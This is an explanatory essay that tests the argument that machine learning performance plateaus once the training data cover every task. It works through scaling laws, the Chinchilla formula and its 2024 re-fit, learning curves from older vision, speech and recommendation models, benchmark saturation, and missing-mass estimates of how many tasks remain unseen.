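# Does machine learning performance have to plateau once the training data cover every task?

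## The argument and the terms it rests on

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its best-known products are large language models (LLMs), which learn largely by predicting text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For years developers improved them mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text with more computing power. Researchers disagree about how long that can go on. Much of the disagreement is about whether enough text exists and whether anyone can afford the computers.

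Another argument concerns what the text contains. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor briefly discuss it in their June 2024 essay, *AI scaling myths*. Text contains examples of tasks, such as translating French or adding numbers. If a model can do little beyond the tasks in its data, more data should stop helping once every task is there. The model would reach a plateau, a stretch over which more data or computation brings almost no improvement on a stated measure.

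### How models learn from data

The simplest case is a model with one task. Its training data are examples labelled with the right answer, such as medical scans marked "tumour" or "no tumour". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe training as a loop. The model starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and guesses the answers. A loss function measures how wrong the guesses are, a learning algorithm changes the parameters to reduce the loss, and the model guesses again. After training, developers try the model on test data, examples they held back, because a model can memorise its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones.

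A good test score is a guide only to how a model will do on similar cases. In *Generality*, Gaynor describes scientists whose tumour model did well on the scans they had held back but was useless on real patients. It had learned to detect rulers. A ruler was evidently a good sign of a tumour in the scans the group had collected, and since the test scans came from the same collection, the test could not expose the mistake. The real patients came from a different distribution, which is the range of cases a model may meet and how often each comes up. A claim about a plateau therefore has to specify the distribution, because a learning curve, which plots performance against the amount of training data, can go flat on one distribution while it is still improving on another.

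Language models need no labels. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin explain that the next item in a sequence can serve as the right answer, so every sentence supplies its own questions. The loss is then a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to show the calculation. Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", gives "like" 0.3 after "I really", and gives "chocolate" 0.2 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 3.0, 1.2 and 1.6. Their average, 1.9, is the loss on the sentence. For a text with N predicted tokens:

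loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 7, as if the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

This first stage of training is called pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes it as training a predictor on a very large corpus of data, and he regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that results. Post-training follows, and its most important method here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on people's preferences from "verifiable"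 rewards, which developers use where an answer is factually right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. Pretraining loss is a property of the model before post-training, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, states that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn, among other things, how to solve science problems and write code.

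An LLM also differs from the tumour model in how it gets its task. Fyshe's *The small discoveries that unleashed the power of LLMs* traces a gradual move from numerical class labels to prompts in ordinary language. A traditional classifier like the tumour model has its task built in. It takes a scan and returns one of two labels, and getting it to do anything else means collecting new examples and training again. With an LLM, the user writes the task into the input, so the same model can translate a paragraph and then debug a program.

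A "task" is a kind of problem, such as adding numbers, and 17 + 25 is one instance of it. The tumour model has a single task however many scans it processes. An LLM has a task distribution, which is the set of tasks it may be given and how often each occurs. Coverage is the extent to which these tasks appear in the training data. A model may still fail to learn a task that its training data cover.

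### The passage in the essay

Narayanan and Kapoor argued against the view that past trends will hold for many more orders of magnitude and may lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). People who hold that view often appeal to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give loss as a function of model size, data or computation. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give the usual form as a power law, y = axᵏ, and report exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 from early work on images, language and audio. With an exponent of −0.1, ten times the computation would reduce the loss by about 21%.

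Narayanan and Kapoor accept the regularity and call it striking, but they object that it concerns the prediction of the next word, which hardly matters to users. Users care instead about new abilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these follow no known law.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether new abilities will stop appearing depends on whether LLMs can extrapolate or only learn the tasks in their training data. They say the evidence is incomplete and allows a wide range of reasonable readings, but they "lean toward the skeptical view" because LLMs tended to do poorly on benchmarks of how efficiently a system acquires skills for unseen tasks. They argue that if LLMs can't do much beyond what they saw in training, more data will at some point no longer help, because "all the tasks that are ever going to be represented in it" are there already. They then write, "Every traditional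 machine learning model eventually plateaus; maybe LLMs are no different."

The passage begins with an "if" and ends with a "maybe", which makes it much more tentative than the essay's main forecast that there is "virtually no chance" of scaling alone leading to AGI. That forecast also rests on other arguments, including the rising cost of data and the commercial pressure for smaller models.

A footnote strengthens the argument by addressing sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each example. Children learn language from far fewer words than LLMs do, and some researchers hope to make LLM training orders of magnitude more sample-efficient. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that debate irrelevant to their point. If the bottleneck is which tasks the data contain, or how hard it is to extrapolate from them, there will be "an upper limit on LLM capabilities regardless of sample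 efficiency". A model that learned ten times as much from each page would reach the limit after fewer pages. The footnote also makes a stronger claim than the main text, which describes a plateau. An upper limit is a ceiling, a level that a given method cannot pass, and a plateau may or may not be one.

### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A model does well only on tasks that appear in its training data.
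2. The tasks that will ever appear there are limited, and eventually all of them do.
3. Once they all appear, more data adds nothing.

So improvement from data stops.

Premise 1 is stricter here than in the essay, where models can't do "much" beyond their data. The essay's wording supports a weaker conclusion, that further data would help only a little. People still use versions of this premise. According to *large language models are general but not that general*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers who want a model to use a web browser may have to build many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks. The article says a typical person generalises far more widely from far less practice. In this version of the premise, "data" includes practice environments as well as text.

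Premise 2 is about the tasks that will ever appear in the data, which need not be all the tasks there are, since people do many things that nobody writes down. The argument therefore doesn't place the plateau at any particular level, such as human level. It also allows people to keep producing text, as long as new text stops containing new kinds of problem.

The essay combines premises 2 and 3 in a single "because" clause, but premise 3 is a separate assumption and does not follow from premise 1. Under premise 1, a model needs examples of a task before it can do the task. Premise 3 is about what happens once the model has those examples. It implies that a million more examples of a task already in the data would not improve the model at that task. Someone could accept that LLMs never extrapolate and still expect them to keep improving for a long time at tasks they have already seen.

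The sentence about traditional models belongs to a different argument. Earlier models levelled off, and LLMs are machine learning models too, so perhaps they will level off as well. This argument depends on the historical record and on how closely LLMs resemble earlier models, not on task coverage. The tumour model, for example, has only one task, which the first labelled scans cover. If it stops improving after a hundred thousand scans, the reason can't be that new tasks ran out. Evidence that older models plateaued would support the comparison with the past, but it wouldn't show whether coverage had anything to do with those plateaus.

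### Three claims about levelling off

People who discuss limits in public tend not to say what is supposed to be levelling off. In *Stanford AI100 report*, for example, Constantin (November 2026) reported that a long-running Stanford study of AI finds that "scaling is hitting limits". This could mean at least three things.

The narrow claim is that performance on a fixed distribution, by a fixed measure, levels off as training data of the same kind accumulate. Real measurements can come close to these conditions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses a series of OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, whose log-perplexity the company measured on one fixed set of held-out material from its own codebase. Premise 2 holds automatically for the narrow claim, since fixing the distribution fixes the list of tasks. Premise 1 is unnecessary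 because the claim doesn't cover tasks outside the data. The claim needs only a mild form of premise 3, that returns from more examples of the same tasks eventually become negligible. But it doesn't extend to other distributions, so a model could be as good as it will ever get at predicting OpenAI's code and still be improving at medicine.

The pretraining claim is that training on text written by people levels off. The list of tasks is open here, since the next batch of text might contain something new, so the coverage argument needs all three premises. (The claim can also be defended without them, by arguing that text will run out or become too expensive.) The claim also needs to specify whether it is about loss or abilities. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss keeps falling along a power law as computation grows, from a strong one, that new abilities appear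 unexpectedly as loss falls. They consider the weak version falsifiable, because a flattening loss curve would refute it, but the strong version unfalsifiable as it stands, because its supporters don't predict which abilities will appear or when. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about abilities, so a loss curve is evidence about it only with a further assumption about how loss and abilities are related.

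The broad claim, that language models as a whole stop improving, needs much stronger versions of the premises. Premise 1 has to hold for every training method, including reinforcement learning. Premises 2 and 3 have to hold for every source of data, including practice environments and synthetic data, which models produce themselves. Even then, the conclusion covers only improvement from data. The broad claim also needs the premise that nothing else, such as better algorithms or more computation at the time of use, makes models better.

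The pretraining claim does not by itself establish the broad claim. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and he attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. An argument from a plateau in pretraining to a plateau in overall performance therefore needs another premise, for instance that later training only draws out what pretraining put in. Raschka comes close to this premise when he says that pretraining equips the model with knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. He doesn't draw the pessimistic conclusion, because he holds that pretraining is not plateauing.

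Someone could also hold the broad claim for reasons unrelated to coverage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as plausible that progress will slow or plateau before 2030, for example because of bottlenecks in data or energy. It describes it as equally plausible that progress will continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not defended the broad claim. In December 2024, amid news reports that several leading developers were struggling with their next models, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was "premature" to declare model scaling dead. They treated the future of AI progress as a separate question, because models were already improving by computing for longer before they answered. They doubted that anyone could predict a slowdown, and said reasonable people could disagree about whether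 one had already happened, because the answer depends heavily on how one measures capability.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after the release of GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor said they expect slow timelines because the effects on society will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, "not because capabilities will hit a wall". More recently, Narayanan commented on Anthropic's figures for how much of its own research AI now leads. He expected that people will be able to hand to AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task. He still foresees a bottleneck in the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise and which he expects people to keep doing.

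## What a plateau is, and whether earlier models reached one

A tumour detector could stop improving after training on a hundred thousand scans for several reasons, some of which wouldn't apply to a different model.

### Three parts of the error

Some scans may be ambiguous. If two patients have identical scans and only one has a tumour, no program given only the scan can be right about both. This is irreducible error, which remains even for the best possible predictor. The model may also be too limited to express the best rule. If it can only measure a scan's average brightness, it will miss a small bright spot however many examples it is trained on. Statisticians call this approximation error. Finally, a model that could express a good rule may not have learned it because it was trained on too few scans. This is estimation error, the only one of the three that more scans of the same kind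 reduce.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote out this split for language models. Let f* be the best possible predictor, f_N the best predictor that a model with N parameters can express, and f_ND the model that training actually produces from D tokens. Writing L for the loss:

L(f_ND) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f_ND) − L(f_N)]

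The terms on the right-hand side are, in order, the irreducible, approximation and estimation errors. They sum to L(f_ND) because everything else cancels.

Under this definition, a poor learning algorithm increases estimation error, as does a shortage of data. Training goes through most of the text once, in small steps, and may end well short of the best settings the data would allow. More data may not fix this.

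Irreducible error depends on the information available to the predictor. Hoffmann and colleagues fix a maximum length for the preceding text. A model given all the preceding text of a detective novel has a lower irreducible error than one given only the last paragraph, because the earlier text may include the murderer's name. Similarly, a blood test might distinguish the two patients whose scans look identical.

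### Why the loss on a fixed distribution must level off

Suppose the distribution and the measure stay fixed as the training data grow, and the loss never rises. Since the loss also can't fall below L(f*), it must approach some limit. For any amount, say 0.01, there is a point after which further data, however much is added, would lower the loss by less than that in total. The same reasoning works for accuracy if it never falls, because it can't exceed 100%.

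So the narrow claim, that performance on a fixed distribution levels off when measured in a fixed way, is true as long as the loss never rises. The proof requires no assumptions about tasks.

The theorem also leaves open where the curve settles and when. The final value may be at the floor or far above it, and the curve may reach it after a thousand examples or only after more text than people will ever write. The theorem is consistent with a translation program that levels off at the standard of a first-year student, and with one that levels off above every human translator. A small remaining improvement in loss can also matter. A reduction of 0.05 per token over a text of 1,000 tokens means that the model gives the actual text about 5 × 10²¹ times as much probability as before.

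The condition that the loss never rises does not always hold. In their review *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) highlight learners that do worse with more training data.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues put numbers on the three parts. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the results, which people usually call the Chinchilla scaling law after the model that the team went on to build:

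L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 estimates the irreducible error. The term with N estimates the approximation error, and the term with D estimates the estimation error. For a model of unlimited size, the N term vanishes, which leaves 1.69 + 410.7/D^0.28. The excess over 1.69 is then about 0.18 at a trillion (10¹²) tokens, 0.09 at ten trillion and 0.05 at a hundred trillion. Each tenfold increase in data cuts the excess roughly in half, so the gains also roughly halve each time, but the curve has no point where learning stops.

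Those constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original figures, and fitted the same kind of formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

They traced the difference to two mistakes. The published exponent of 0.28 had been rounded from 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 10¹¹ tokens. The original team had also averaged its fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so its fitting program stopped too early. One sign that the re-fit is better is that its best ratio of data to model size is about 20 tokens per parameter, while the original formula gives about 70. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla itself on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with their other two methods.

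For a model of unlimited size, the two formulas compare as follows:

| Training tokens | Excess, 2022 formula | Loss, 2022 formula | Excess, 2024 re-fit | Loss, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 0.179 | 1.869 | 0.085 | 1.902 |
| 10¹³ | 0.094 | 1.784 | 0.037 | 1.854 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.049 | 1.739 | 0.016 | 1.833 |

The re-fit's data term is less than half as large as the 2022 formula's at a trillion tokens and shrinks faster, but its floor is higher. At ten trillion tokens the 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.784, which is impossible under the re-fit because it is below the floor of 1.817. Both formulas were fitted to largely the same training runs, and the standard error on the re-fit's floor is 0.03, so the runs don't show whether a loss of 1.784 is possible.

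Real models also have a limited size. Under the re-fit, a model with 50 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens has an approximation error of about 0.09, about the same as its estimation error. Adding data alone would remove at most half of the excess loss.

The figures for a hundred trillion tokens are unreliable because that is 200 times as much text as the largest of those runs used. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on training runs bigger than the ones used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew. Developers have found the formula useful for deciding how to divide a budget between model size and data, but that isn't evidence for the floor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out a derivation in which the floor is a constant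 that drops out when solving for the best model size. The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the other constants, and it stays nearly the same at every budget because the two exponents are nearly equal.

### Flat stretches that are not ceilings

Irreducible error limits every method that uses the same inputs, whereas approximation error limits only the model that has it. A curve can also go flat for a while before it reaches either limit.

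*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) gives a mathematical model in which this happens. In it, a language model learns concepts from texts and uses them to acquire skills, which come in levels from basic to advanced. Two skills at the same level become linked once enough pairs of their concepts occur together in the training texts and the language model has the more basic skills that both require. It can then combine any skills connected by a chain of links. Random graph theory implies that the largest connected group grows abruptly. With 1,000 skills at a level, almost none belong to a large connected group while the average skill has fewer than one link. Once the average passes one, a large group forms and soon includes most of the skills.

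Each level thus switches on fairly suddenly as the model and its training data grow, and advanced levels switch on later. Accuracy on a task depends on which levels the task draws on. In one of their examples, the skills cluster about a fifth of the way up a 100-level scale, three fifths of the way up, and near the top. Accuracy therefore rises in three steps, with flat stretches between them. During the flat stretches the model is still forming links at higher levels, but those links don't raise the score.

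The plateaus follow from the mix of levels that Nayak and Varshney chose. A task whose skills form one cluster shows a single smooth rise. Nayak and Varshney say a plateau indicates the possibility of further jumps, but an observer who has only the score can't distinguish a pause from the end of the last rise.

Scores may also stop rising because models are already near the highest score a test allows. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but further progress looks possible, they call it stagnated, though they acknowledge that the two are often hard to tell apart. By their index, 29 of the 60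 benchmarks show high or very high saturation. Tests with more questions tend to be less saturated, so some of the flattening probably comes from coarse measurement.

The figure of 29 depends on a debatable choice about how to calculate statistical error. The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the statistical error in that gap, and Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error as though a test with n questions had only √n of them. They do this so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose the top models score around 90% on a 400-question test and the gap between first and fifth is three points. Their index comes to 0.90, which they class as very high saturation. If all 400 questions were counted, it would be 0.14, which they class as low. In their own checks, changing this setting hardly affects the ranking of the benchmarks but moves most of them to another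 category.

If the test was sound, saturation may mean that the models have mastered the task, which is good news. In other cases the test is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues mention the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that many often-failed problems had checks that reject correct solutions, so even a perfect programmer would lose marks.

Even a real ceiling may hold only for the training methods of its time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the scores of thousands of models to estimate the highest accuracy developers could expect from a given amount of pretraining computation. On four of six benchmarks, the limits they fitted to one period's models still held for the next period's. On difficult mathematics problems, the limit kept rising, so later models did better with the same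 pretraining computation.

### What the older learning curves look like

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that every traditional machine learning model eventually plateaus, but one of the older cases is evidence against this. In 2001 Banko and Brill used portions of a billion-word corpus to train programs to choose the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". Hestness, Narang and colleagues interpreted the results as a power law in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), which means the error was still falling as the data grew. The programs had one task, and even a small portion of the corpus covered it. If covering a task were enough to cause a plateau, the error should have stopped falling almost immediately.

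Hestness and colleagues at Baidu ran a much larger study of the same kind. They trained neural networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on pieces of a dataset, starting with 0.1% or less in some cases and roughly doubling the amount each time, and they increased the size of the models along with the data. Once there were enough examples to beat guessing, the error followed a power law in all four areas, but the exponents differed widely. For speech the exponent was about −0.30, so ten times the data halves the error. For word-based language models it was about −0.066, so halving the loss takes almost 40,000 times the data. The language curve would look like a plateau on a chart with ordinary axes, but on logarithmic axes it is still falling at a steady rate.

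When the team held model size fixed, performance did plateau. The smallest speech model it charted, with 1.7 million parameters, stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings. A model with 6 million parameters stopped at around 860 hours, and one with 87 million stayed near the trend up to much larger amounts. All three had the same task and used recordings from the same collection of almost 12,000 hours. Their curves flattened in order of model size, as one would expect if the cause was approximation error. If the cause had been a lack of new information in the recordings, the three curves should have flattened at the same point.

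Some apparent plateaus came from poor training. The word-based models began to depart from the trend at 10% of their text corpus, and the character-based ones at 2%. For large models, increasing the learning rate and the number of examples per step usually closed much of the gap. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reaches a related conclusion using an artificial set-up in which one network learns to imitate another, so the model is certainly able to represent the right answer. The error still levelled off, which the paper attributes to a "learning deficiency", a failure of training to find the answer. In the three-part split this counts as estimation error, but more data would not remove it.

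None of the real applications that Hestness and colleagues studied reached irreducible error. They confirmed such a floor only on toy problems, and a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), placed most existing large-scale applications in the power-law stretch as well. Clear cases of a plateau come mostly from settings where someone can calculate the floor. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) analyses a simplified version of recovering a clean signal from a noisy measurement. The noise sets a minimum error, and once the error from having too few examples is small by comparison, more examples don't help.

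The best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's side comes from object detection. Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Need More Training Data?*, studied detectors that slide templates over an image and look for matching patterns of edges. They collected about 81,000 labelled objects in 11 categories, such as buses and horses, compared with about 6,000 in the usual training set. They let the detectors use more templates as the data grew, so that one template could match side views of a bus and another front views. Performance still seemed to level off at about ten templates and a hundred examples per template.

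Two further results complicate that picture. First, the curves were still rising, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but so slowly that even the steepest, for motorbikes, would reach 95% average precision only with about 10¹² examples. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how few false alarms it raises. Second, the templates reached 76% with 900 training faces, while a detector built from movable parts, such as eyes and mouth, reached 91% with fewer than 200, using the same edge features. The features therefore contained enough information to do far better, and irreducible error can't explain the 76%.

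Part of the gain came from facial landmarks that people had marked in the training images. Without those marks, the parts-based detector reached only 79%. But the marks add no information to the test images, so the conclusion about irreducible error stands. Zhu and colleagues also built an intermediate detector that shared parts between examples but allowed only arrangements seen in training. It reached 85%. They attribute the remaining six points to the full model's ability to assemble new arrangements. The rigid templates had both approximation and estimation error, since adding templates left each one with fewer examples. The data always covered the task of finding faces but included too few examples of the rarer shapes.

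Other detectors gained more from extra data. *Fast R-CNN* (2015) cites the saturation result and reports that its neural-network detector's score rose from 66.9% to 70.0% when the training set roughly tripled. In *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015), a parts-based detector improved modestly with more data, while an exemplar-based one improved without any sign of saturating. The exemplar-based detector still performed worse than the parts-based one.

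Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, trained image recognition networks on 300 million images with labels in 18,291 categories to test whether performance levels off at that scale. The standard training set had stayed at about a million images for years. Performance on several vision tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of images. Larger networks gained more from the data. Object detection improved by 3% with a 152-layer network and by 1.87% with a 50-layer one.

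Earlier researchers had reported a plateau at 100 million images. Sun and colleagues suggest that those researchers' networks were too small, and that their images all came from Flickr and had noisier labels. They think network size mattered more. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a review of work on these very large image collections, reports that model capacity appeared to limit performance in all the papers it covers.

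Sun and colleagues also ran an experiment that is probably the closest these older cases come to a test of coverage. *How much data do you need?* (2024) recounts that they compared the full set of categories with a subset of 941 and found that the benefit came from having more images, not more labels. A category of object is not a task in the sense used here, but the result suggests that most of the benefit came from new examples of familiar kinds of thing. Variety may have mattered more in a later experiment. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that a model learned better from a collection of 3 billion images than from the 300 million, even before it had gone through the smaller collection once. Neither training run had repeated an image by then, so the number of images can't explain the difference. Something in the contents of the larger collection must have helped, perhaps its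 wider range of about 30,000 labels.

Recommendation systems, which predict what a user will click on or buy, provide a more recent case of a whole design that gained little from more parameters. *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (2022) measured how the loss of a standard design changed as researchers enlarged its different components. It concluded that "parameter scaling is out of steam for the model architecture under study", as quoted in *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025). More data still helped, and the study recommended adding data until a better architecture was available.

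One older type of recommendation model did reach a plateau. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), its effectiveness stagnated at around 200 billion parameters, whereas Meta's HSTU grew to 1.5 trillion. HSTU treats a user's history as a sequence and predicts the next item or action, much as a language model predicts the next token. These parameter counts can be misleading, because recommendation models can keep most of their parameters in huge lookup tables for users and items, and the part that does the computing may be tiny. But smaller experiments also indicate that the sequence approach scales. *Scaling Law of Large Sequential Recommendation Models* (2023) found a regular improvement from about 98,000 parameters to 800 million, even with limited data. Both designs predict what people will choose, so the older one can't have stalled for lack of new tasks. It stalled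 because extra parameters did not reduce its approximation error.

Viering and Loog found that many learning curves follow a power law or an exponential, while others have odd shapes, and concluded that "no universal model can be identified". An exponential curve flattens far sooner than a power law, so you can't predict when a system's improvement will become negligible just from knowing that it uses machine learning.

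### What past cases can show about a new kind of model

"Every traditional machine learning model eventually plateaus" is almost trivially true in one sense. On a fixed distribution, any model whose loss never rises must level off. This applies to LLMs too, whatever earlier models did, but we can't infer from it how good they will be when they level off. The comparison with earlier models is only informative if the claim means that models stop improving at amounts of data people actually reach, and at a level that leaves much to be desired. In that sense, "every" is too strong, because some of the curves above were still improving when the data ended.

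A supporter of the comparison could drop "every" and still have a decent argument. A speech model of fixed size predictably runs out of capacity, as would an LLM of fixed size. The edge templates and the older recommendation models are more worrying precedents, because their gains dwindled even when researchers enlarged the models. LLMs might be another family of this kind. Their losses have so far fallen smoothly over a wide range of sizes, which never happened with the templates, but that doesn't rule out a limit at larger sizes.

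The same cases show a second pattern, though. The small speech models, the edge templates and the older recommendation models all plateaued, but a bigger or different model then did the same job better. The first pattern suggests that pretraining on human text will level off, and the second suggests that another method will continue improving from there. If both predictions are right, the pretraining claim is true, but the broad claim that language models as a whole stop improving is false.

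Neither pattern is strong statistical evidence, because researchers tend to study learning curves where they already suspect something interesting and rarely publish uninteresting ones. They also tend to identify an architecture's limit only after something else has beaten it. Zhu and colleagues point out that they couldn't calculate the irreducible error of their edge features, and that only a better detector could show how far the templates were from it. Someone looking at the templates alone in 2010 could reasonably have taken 76% for the limit of face detection from edge features.

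The main weakness of the comparison for the argument about coverage is that almost all these systems, like the tumour detector, had one task each. Many of them kept improving long after the first batch of data had covered that task, which is good evidence against the premise that more data adds nothing once the tasks are covered. But we can't tell from their learning curves what would happen to a model that learns thousands of tasks from the same text and then gets no new ones.

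## What it means for data to cover the tasks, and what remains to be learned afterwards

Training data can cover a task to different degrees. At a minimum, the data contain one instance of the task. They may also contain enough instances for the model to learn the task. Beyond that, they may sample it so densely that almost any new instance closely resembles a training instance.

One sum, such as "17 + 25 = 42", is enough for addition to appear in the training data. A model needs more sums than that to work out how carrying works. Sampling addition densely takes far more, because there are 100 million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 10,000. A model needs dense sampling if it copies the answer to the most similar sum, but not if it has learned the rule. The face templates of Zhu and colleagues were like the model that copies, so a shortage of rarer face shapes limited their performance.

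Narayanan and Kapoor write about the tasks "represented" in the data, which could refer to any of these degrees of coverage. It matters which degree is meant, because data can fully achieve the first while barely achieving the second.

### The chance that the next task is new

Suppose the kth most common task has a frequency proportional to 1/k². The second task is then a quarter as common as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as common. If there are infinitely many tasks, the first accounts for about 61% of all encounters, the second for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%.

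After a model has trained on D examples, some tasks will still be missing from its data. Statisticians call their combined frequency the missing mass. It is the chance that the next example belongs to a task that has never appeared. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give its expected value, where pₖ is the frequency of task k:

expected missing mass = Σ pₖ (1 − pₖ)ᴰ

Each term is the chance that none of the D examples comes from task k, multiplied by the chance that the next one does. The missing mass always tends to zero as D grows, at a rate that depends on the task frequencies.

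*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) uses this to derive learning curves for a learner that memorises. The learner gets a task right if it has seen the task at least once and fails otherwise, so its error is the missing mass. For the 1/k² list, Hutter's method gives an error of about 0.69/√D, which is 0.69% after 10,000 examples and 0.069% after a million, so 100 times as much data cuts the error only tenfold. More generally, if frequencies fall as 1/k^(1+α), the error falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

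If the list has only m tasks, all equally common, the error after D examples is (1 − 1/m)ᴰ, or roughly e^(−D/m). With 100 tasks, it is below 0.005% after 1,000 examples. The error can't fall exponentially if the list is endless. Even if each task is half as common as the one before, the error falls only about as fast as 1/D.

The error of a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters falls as 1/√D or 1/D once data are plentiful, but researchers have measured slower curves in large neural networks. Hutter conjectures that these slower curves can be explained only if real data have unbounded complexity. If he is right, premise 2 is doubtful, because the list of things to learn would have no end. But a long enough finite list would produce the same curve over any range measured so far.

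In practice nobody knows the frequencies, so the missing mass has to be estimated from the data. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Their estimate, called the Good–Turing estimate, is the number of tasks that appear exactly once, divided by the number of examples. It works because if you take each example out of the data in turn, its task is absent from the rest only if that task appears once. The estimate is therefore the fraction of examples whose task would have been new. On the 1/k² list, 10,000 examples contain about 138 different tasks, of which about 69 appear once, so the estimate is 69/10,000, or 0.69%, which matches the formula. Geneticists use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes they have to sequence to find a given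 share of the variants.

The estimate is unreliable for some distributions. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) reports that its relative error becomes small when frequencies follow a rough power law but not when they fall geometrically. If each task is half as common as the last, a million examples contain, on average, only one or two tasks that appear once, and the count could easily be zero or three by chance. With the 1/k² list, about 690 tasks appear once in a million examples, so chance matters much less. No estimator works for every distribution. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that it may be a bad idea to assume that the missing mass is zero. People make that assumption when they conclude that a training set is complete because it contains every task they can think of.

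Applying Good–Turing to language models would involve two further difficulties. It assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as past ones, so it can't account for tasks people haven't invented yet. It also requires someone to decide when two examples belong to the same task.

### From appearing to being learned

Few learners master a task from one example, so I assume here that each task needs 100. The table below compares the endless list with a list of exactly 100 tasks, again with frequencies proportional to 1/k². A task counts as learned once its expected number of examples reaches 100, and the unlearned share is the fraction of encounters that involve a task the model hasn't learned.

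| Examples | Endless list: appeared | Endless list: learned | Endless list: unlearned share | 100 tasks: appeared | 100 tasks: learned | 100 tasks: unlearned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 138 | 7 | 8.1% | 83 | 7 | 7.5% |
| 100,000 | 437 | 24 | 2.5% | 100 | 24 | 1.9% |
| 1 million | 1,380 | 78 | 0.8% | 100 | 78 | 0.2% |
| 10 million | 4,370 | 246 | 0.25% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 million | 13,800 | 780 | 0.08% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

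With 100 tasks, all of them have almost certainly appeared by 100,000 examples, but the model has learned only 24. A million examples teach it about 78. Learning ends near 1.6 million, when the rarest task reaches its hundredth example. So the model needs about 16 times as much data to learn every task as it needs to meet every task, and it keeps improving throughout. (If someone could collect exactly 100 examples of each task, 10,000 would do, so choosing the data well can matter a great deal.)

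This is a counterexample to premise 3, that more data adds nothing once all the tasks appear. But it also shows that the argument is partly right, because more data does eventually become useless if the list is finite and each task needs only a limited number of examples. That point comes later than the premise implies, and there is no such point for the endless list.

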